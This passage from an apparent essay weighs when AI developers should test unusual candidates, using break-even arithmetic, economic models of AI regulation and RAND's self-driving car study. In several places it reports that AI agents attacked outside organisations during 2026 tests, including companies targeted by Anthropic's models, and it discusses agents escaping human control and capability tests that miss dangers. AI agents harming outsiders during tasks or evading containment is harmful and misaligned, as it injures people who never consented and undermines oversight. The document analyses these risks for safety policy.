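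The story of neural networks also doesn't show how often ideas that look foolish succeed. People retell it because neural networks won, and they have mostly forgotten the ideas that looked foolish in 1969 and failed. People do remember Cyc, a later project that Douglas Lenat, who also wrote EURISKO, began in 1984. His team tried to write down common sense by hand, as millions of separate statements. Many researchers doubted that this would work, and it has not produced the general machine intelligence Lenat hoped for. If 10,000 ideas looked foolish and 10 of them worked, the history books would contain the 10 successes and very few of the 9,990 failures. To find the real rate, someone has to list the ideas before their results are known, as Si and colleagues did on a small scale.

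### Promise and danger

These studies all concern how promising an idea is, as measured by benchmark results, revenue, citations or reviewers' opinions. None of the researchers asked experts to predict which candidates would harm someone during a test, so the results don't show how well experts can do this.

Experts might be better at judging whether a test is dangerous than whether an idea will work. Someone who can't guess which of two training methods will work better may still see that an agent with hacking instructions and an open internet connection could attack strangers, because that depends largely on what the agent can reach. Experts might also be worse at judging danger, since the harm may come from an ability or habit that no earlier system has shown. The incidents of 2026 include some clear misjudgements, such as OpenAI's decision in June to let a suspicious run continue, but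 people remember these decisions because they went wrong. Nobody has counted the times when testers correctly judged a run to be safe, or stopped one that would have done harm.

Testers could start such a count by writing down, before each evaluation, how likely they think the agent is to go out of bounds. At the AI Security Institute's rate of about one run in 12, a few hundred runs would give them enough cases to compare with their forecasts. Testers would have no such record to learn from for very rare harms.

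### Whether a rejected idea is lost

A wrongful rejection does less damage if someone else tries the idea soon afterwards. This often happens in medicine. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* found that 243 (73%) of the 331 articles one journal rejected eventually appeared elsewhere, on average 8.8 months later than the articles the journal had accepted. Siler and colleagues could identify the highly cited rejects in their study only because other journals had published them.

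Delay can still do harm. For six months, Bing neglected an idea worth more than $100 million a year, and so lost over $50 million in the United States. People can die when a medical treatment arrives late. These losses are limited, but an idea that nobody ever tries may be lost for good.

A rejected AI proposal is probably less likely than a rejected manuscript to get a second chance elsewhere. A researcher whose paper is rejected has a finished manuscript and a strong reason to send it to another journal. An engineer whose employer turns down a proposal has only a description, which is often confidential. To take up the idea, another company would have to think of it independently or hire the engineer.

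Much also depends on whether different judges make the same mistakes. Suppose ten developers consider a good idea and each has an 80% chance of rejecting it. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all ten reject it is

0.8^10

or about 11%. If they all follow the same reasoning, it remains 80%. Wen and colleagues' experts barely agreed with one another, and *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* reports only modest agreement between editors of the same journal screening the same submissions. Both findings suggest that a good idea has a fair chance elsewhere. On the other hand, the long neglect of neural networks shows that a whole field can share a doubt, and the leading AI companies read the same papers and hire from the same few groups.

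A dangerous idea is also more likely to be tested when several developers judge it independently. If each of the ten developers has an 80% chance of turning down a candidate that would do serious harm, there is an 89% chance that at least one will test it.

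## How to decide which candidates to test

Experts can't reliably pick out the good candidates in advance, but a developer can still estimate whether testing a group of them is worthwhile on average. She needs a rough idea of how often such candidates succeed or do harm, and how large the gains and harms would be. Economists have modeled similar choices, and researchers have applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars.

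### A break-even calculation

Suppose a candidate has a probability *p* of proving good and would then be worth *V*. Running the test costs *c*. There is also a probability *q* that the candidate will damage someone or something outside the test, and the damage would amount to *H*. On average, the test is worth running if

*pV* > *c* + *qH*

The developer has to express value and harm in the same unit, such as millions of dollars, which is awkward when the harm includes injuries. The value should include whatever people later build from the candidate, since that may be where much of an odd idea's value comes from.

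In an example with invented figures, a developer has 1,000 candidates, of which 5 are worth 100 units each and the rest are worth nothing. Her reviewers pass 200 that look promising, including 3 of the 5 good ones. The other 2 are among the 800 rejected candidates, and she will never discover them unless she tests them.

Testing all 800 at 0.1 units each costs 80 units and gains 200, which leaves 120. If each test has a 1% chance of doing harm, she should expect 8 harmful tests. Wide testing therefore pays if the average harmful test does less than

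120 ÷ 8 = 15 units

of harm. The same calculation for the 200 promising candidates gives 140 units. If a harmful test typically does 50 units of harm, she should test the promising candidates and leave the others alone.

The answer depends heavily on how well the reviewers choose. If they had kept 4 of the 5 good candidates, the break-even point for the rejected 800 would fall to 2.5 units. If they had chosen at random, they would have kept 1 on average, and the break-even point would rise to 40. The answer also depends on the cost of testing. If each test cost 0.25 units, testing all 800 would use up the entire gain, so it would not be worthwhile even if every test were harmless. If each good candidate were worth 1,000 units, the break-even point would be 240, so the case for wide testing is stronger where a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, as at Bing.

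### Adding a screen for danger

The developer can also have reviewers screen the 800 for danger without considering how promising they look. Suppose this screen drops 5% of the candidates regardless of their value and catches 90% of the harmful ones. She loses 5% of the expected gain, and the expected number of harmful tests falls from 8 to 0.8.

Another option is to try all 800 in containment first. Suppose this costs 0.1 units per candidate, harms nobody, keeps both good candidates and removes 95% of the worthless ones. About 42 candidates then go on to a real-world test, which costs another 0.1 units each.

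| Policy for the 800 (illustrative) | Expected gain | Cost of tests | Expected harmful tests | Break-even harm per harmful test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test all in the real world | 200 | 80 | 8 | 15 |
| Screen for danger, then test | 190 | 76 | 0.8 | 142.5 |
| Contained trial, then test the survivors | 200 | 84.2 | 0.42 | about 276 |

The danger screen is worth having even though it sometimes rejects a good candidate. It lowers the net gain by 6 units but prevents 7.2 harmful tests, so it prevents more harm than the gain it gives up if the average harmful test does more than about 0.83 units of harm. A contained trial does better still in this example, because most candidates are worthless and never need to reach the outside world.

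Both results depend on generous assumptions. Nobody has shown that reviewers can spot 90% of harmful candidates, and containment has sometimes failed.

### A tiny chance of an enormous harm

Now suppose that each candidate also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster worth a billion units of harm. That adds 1,000 units of expected harm per candidate, or 800,000 for the whole group, far more than the net gain of 120. Yet the developer would have a more than 99.9% chance of testing all 800 without a disaster, and she could then conclude that she had been right to test them.

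Choosing more promising candidates would not help, because the 200 that passed the first screen offer a net gain of 280 units and would bring 200,000 units of expected harm. A danger screen that caught 90% of potential disasters would still leave 80,000 units of expected harm among the candidates that the first screen rejected.

For the 800 to break even, ignoring all smaller harms, the chance of disaster would have to be below 1.5 in 10 billion per candidate. The developer would need about 20 billion harmless tests to be 95% confident of that, so she would have to rely instead on an argument about what the candidate can do.

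The developer should worry about a one-in-a-million chance of disaster when a candidate has the ability and reach to do enormous harm, not whenever an idea looks strange. Otherwise, anyone could veto any test by imagining a large enough disaster. The probability is easier to bound for some candidates than for others. A program of hand-written grammar rules on a disconnected laptop has no way to cause a disaster, however wrong its reviewers are about its quality. A highly capable agent with internet access has many possible ways, and nobody can yet show that all of them are closed.

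### How small risks add up

A risk that seems acceptable in one test can become nearly certain over a long programme. If each of *n* independent tests has a probability *q* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each test carries a 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% after 100 tests, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. To keep the total risk of 1,000 tests to 1%, a developer would have to reduce the risk of each test to about one in 100,000. If ten developers each took that 1% risk, the chance that at least one of them had a disaster would still be nearly 10%.

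Tests are not always independent. Suppose a developer's 1,000 tests are all harmless unless she has set up the test environment wrongly, in which case every one causes a disaster. If the chance of that mistake is 0.1%, the chance of any disaster is only 0.1%, but the expected number of disasters is still one, because all 1,000 would happen together. If she runs the tests a few at a time, she can stop at the first sign of trouble, provided she notices it and the damage isn't fatal.

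### Why a company tests too little

These calculations count harm to everyone, but a company usually bears only part of the harm it does. If the developer in the example had to pay for only a tenth of it, testing all 800 candidates would look profitable to her as long as each harmful test did less than 150 units of harm, which is ten times the limit when all harm is counted. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

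Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a single developer who decides how novel an algorithm to build and when to release it. The benefit to users, *u*, rises with novelty. So does the uncertainty about harm, σ², which is zero for existing technology. The developer charges users the full value of the benefit but feels the harm only as one person among *N* households and herself. After adjusting for the number of users, she prefers to release the algorithm without testing it for external harm if

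σ² ≤ *u*

while society as a whole would prefer an untested release only if

σ² ≤ *u* ÷ (*N* + 1)

For example, if the benefit were 100 and there were 99 households, society would want a test whenever the uncertainty exceeded 1, but the developer would want one only when it exceeded 100.

| Uncertainty about harm | What the developer prefers | What is best for society |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Release at once | Release at once |
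| Medium | Release at once | Test first |
| High | Test first | Test first |

The middle range is wider for larger populations. The developer and society also disagree after a test that reveals moderate harm. The developer still wants to release the algorithm, though society would be better off without it.

Companies already beta-test products on small groups of users, but mainly to learn whether the products work. The tests in the model measure how a product affects everyone else, and a company has less reason to pay for that information.

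Being able to test an algorithm before release can also justify pursuing more novel ideas. In the model, when nobody can test before an irreversible release, the best level of novelty for society is always lower than the developer would choose. When testing is possible, it can be higher, because society would test more often than the developer and withdraw harmful algorithms more readily.

### Approval, liability and compulsory tests

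Guerreiro and colleagues then compared ways of correcting the developer's incentives. Making the developer pay for all harm to others works, because her interests then match society's. Letting a regulator approve or refuse each release isn't enough, because she still builds something too risky in the first place.

In practice, a company can't pay more than it has, so the model limits the company's payment to its revenue from the algorithm. Under this limit, the company makes the right decision once it knows the harm, but before that it takes too many risks because other people bear the worst losses.

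Combining this limited liability with compulsory testing solves the problem whenever testing is the right choice for society. When immediate release would have been better, the test delays it. Guerreiro and colleagues consider this a minor drawback because a test usually takes only a short part of an algorithm's life.

The model assumes that a test on a tiny group reveals all the external harm while causing almost none. Tests of AI agents can violate both assumptions. In 2026, agents attacked outsiders during tests, and some of their developers did not notice for months. A compulsory test is clearly useful only if it is well contained and somebody examines the results.

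### Whether people can undo the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that people may discover harms only by using a technology widely. In its model, a planner who represents society decides what share of people will use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* per period, but with probability μ it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If the technology is harmful, the chance of learning this in the first period equals the share of people who use it in that period. The planner gives the second period a slightly lower weight, δ.

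If society can withdraw the technology, full use from the start is worth

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*

in total. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the gain in the second, when society keeps the technology only if it has proved harmless. Full use is therefore worthwhile if

μ ≤ (1 + δ)*b* ÷ (*d* + δ*b*)

(Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own expression for the total gives a plus.)

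With an illustrative benefit of 1, damage of 4 and weight of 0.9, the planner should go ahead if the chance that AI is harmful is below about 39%. Without the opportunity to learn, the limit would be 25%. At a 28% chance, going ahead has an expected loss of 0.12 in the first period but an expected gain of 0.65 in the second.

If the technology is irreversible, everyone who adopts it in the first period is stuck with it in the second. The model then gives these best levels of first-period use, for the same illustrative values:

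| Initial chance that AI is harmful | No way to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 28% | None | Full | 42% |
| 50% | None | None | None |

Irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious, but a mildly pessimistic one should still try the technology on a limited scale, because that is the only way to learn. A very pessimistic planner should not try it at all.

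Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) had concluded more cautiously that society should adopt such a technology gradually while it learns about the risks. Gans traces the difference to their assumption that harms come to light over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. He calls this "lab learning". If lab learning works, people can learn about the harms without using the technology, and irreversibility becomes a reason to wait. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it.

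A developer can consider each danger separately. Isolated tests can reveal a good deal about an agent's hacking ability, so there is little reason to expose the public to the agent to learn about it. The agent's effects on schoolwork or public debate may become clear only when people use it. Gans is mainly concerned with this kind of harm, along with job losses and misinformation, and he treats catastrophe as a worry about much more general AI. His model would have to include far greater damage, and no option to withdraw the agent, to describe one that might escape human control.

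The two models also make extreme assumptions about how much a small test reveals. Guerreiro and colleagues assume it reveals everything. In Gans's model, a test on 1% of people has only a 1% chance of revealing the harm. Real tests fall somewhere in between. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for a general audience, recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, an approach close to staged testing.

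Gans gives another reason to keep unusual candidates. If the dominant design turns out to be harmful, society needs a working alternative, but companies and scientists tend to concentrate on a few designs. He cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped early design choices more than safety and efficiency did. He suggests that governments fund designs that nobody is developing. A developer who rejects every unusual candidate may later have no alternative if her main design fails.

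### The cost of waiting for better self-driving cars

This reasoning can be applied to self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated how many people would die if regulators kept the cars off the market until they were nearly perfect. RAND summarises the study in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

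| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting would therefore lead to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. The early cars improve with use and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the late ones go on sale.

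Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios, varying how fast autonomous cars improved, how quickly people bought them and how much safer ordinary cars became. Introducing autonomous cars early saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports estimated savings of thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

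The result depends on the assumption that cars need widespread use to improve. Kalra and Groves recognised that waiting might do little harm if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. Waymo's record casts some doubt on that judgement, because a fairly small fleet achieved good safety, although only in the cities where it operated. The scenario also started too early, since nobody could buy a fully driverless car in 2020. The estimate is best read as a comparison of policies under stated assumptions.

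The early cars in RAND's study are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale, so the study does not justify putting dangerous prototypes on public roads. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a serious crash could turn the public against the whole industry. RAND also disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the work.

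### How to know when a car is safe enough

Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had passed the threshold. A 10% reduction in deaths is particularly hard to detect. At the 2024 American rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about 240 deaths over 20 billion miles. A fleet that was 10% safer would be involved in about 216, a difference only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

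Less serious crashes are more common than fatal ones, so they provide evidence sooner. But Koopman and Widen warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that the rate of less serious crashes may not accurately predict deaths. One faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it, whereas human drivers rarely all start making the same new mistake at once.

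A fair comparison also has to account for differences in cars and roads. A new self-driving car with automatic emergency braking may have a better safety record than the average car just because the average car is older and lacks that feature. Koopman and Widen describe a possible case in which the computer driver makes the car less safe, but the safety record doesn't show it because the car has better brakes.

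Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo make the current case for speed in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, which puts American road deaths in 2024 at 39,345, or about 108 a day. They accept that outsiders need much better data to check the industry's claims. In December 2025, only one company had published enough for a rigorous analysis, and as far as they knew, only Waymo had released its mileage in usable detail.

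They also cite airbags, which first reached the public in the early 1970s. Airbags caused an estimated 320 deaths up to 2009, and frontal airbags saved an estimated 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Early designs endangered some occupants, such as those sitting out of position, and manufacturers improved the designs. Airbags are a good example of learning by use, but the people they put at risk were mostly occupants of the cars they were meant to make safer.

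### Harm to people who did not agree to the test

A total of lives saved and lost does not show who faces the danger. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that the argument from delay treats saving the most lives as the only aim. People may reasonably reject a technology that protects drivers at the expense of cyclists, even if it reduces deaths overall.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman gives a deliberately extreme example in which self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would call that a success. Koopman and Widen also argue that a good overall record doesn't excuse negligence in a particular case, just as saving 1,000 lives doesn't entitle someone to commit a homicide.

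Early testing can also transfer risk from future people to present ones, as when pedestrians today face the danger of an immature system so that later pedestrians will have a better one. Supporters of early introduction can answer that the people human drivers kill during a delay did not consent to it either. This is a serious reply, but many people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to leave an existing one in place. The reply is also weaker for a candidate whose benefits are still a guess than for a car with a good record.

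Koopman would replace the single total with several minimum standards, and success on one could not make up for failure on another. A self-driving car would have to be no more dangerous overall than human drivers, avoid substantially raising the risk to any identifiable group, and obey traffic rules unless it had good reason not to.

A developer of AI agents could do the same by setting a limit on the risk to outsiders before she compares gains and losses. Hugging Face and the companies that Anthropic's models attacked had not agreed to take part in a test and stood to gain little from it. With such a limit, she would sometimes have to reject a test whose expected benefits were larger than its harms, unless she found organisations willing to serve as targets. Volunteers can't solve the problem when a test could harm everyone. Only governments could plausibly accept that risk on the public's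 behalf, and many people would dispute that even governments could.

### Dangers that the tests underestimate

The break-even calculation also requires an estimate of how dangerous a candidate is, and tests tend to underestimate it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this by placing dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity. In the model, testers record the highest level that a system demonstrates. They can miss abilities but never record one the system lacks, so the result is a lower bound.

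If the tests have the same sensitivity, *r*, at every level, the chance that they will reveal a system which has passed a danger threshold by a distance *g* is

1 − e^(−*rg*)

With an illustrative sensitivity of 0.5, testers would catch a system one level beyond the threshold 39% of the time and a system four levels beyond it 86% of the time. On average, they would rate systems about two levels too low. The error grows if they have few good tests for the most severe abilities, which seems likely because no earlier system has had those abilities. Bova and colleagues advise dividing effort between tests for abilities close to those of present systems and tests for more severe dangers.

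A developer who relies on such results will underestimate the harm, perhaps most for the candidates that matter most. She can allow for this by assuming that a candidate is somewhat more dangerous than the results suggest, though how much more is a matter of judgement. Bova and colleagues assume in the model that the tester knows how sensitive the tests are, but they accept that this is hard to estimate in such a young field.

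### Rivals who test anyway

If a competitor is likely to test a dangerous candidate anyway, a developer has less reason to reject it, but rejecting it is not necessarily pointless. Her restraint would prevent less harm, but her test would also add less benefit, because the competitor would probably find the good candidates too.

In the earlier example, suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will test the same 800 candidates. Her tests then add 20% of the 200 units, or 40 units, to what society would have gained anyway. That is half of what the tests cost, even before she counts any harm. She may add a little more by finding the good candidates sooner. But being first may be worth most of the 200 units to the company, so a rival can make a test more attractive to the company while making it less valuable to everyone else.

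The public can still benefit if a cautious developer tests before a careless rival, because she might find a fault and publish a remedy before the rival encounters it. She can make this argument honestly only if her test is safer than the rival's and she shares what she learns.

Bova and colleagues note that competition can also keep companies from developing good tests or acting on the results. A regulator can correct this by imposing the same tests and liability on every company, but only within its own territory. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that national rules are enough when an algorithm harms only the country that uses it, but that governments generally have to cooperate when the harm crosses borders. Cooperation is harder if some governments have aims other than their people's welfare. An agent with internet access can reach computers in almost any country, so a national regulator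 can't protect its public from every test that a foreign developer runs.
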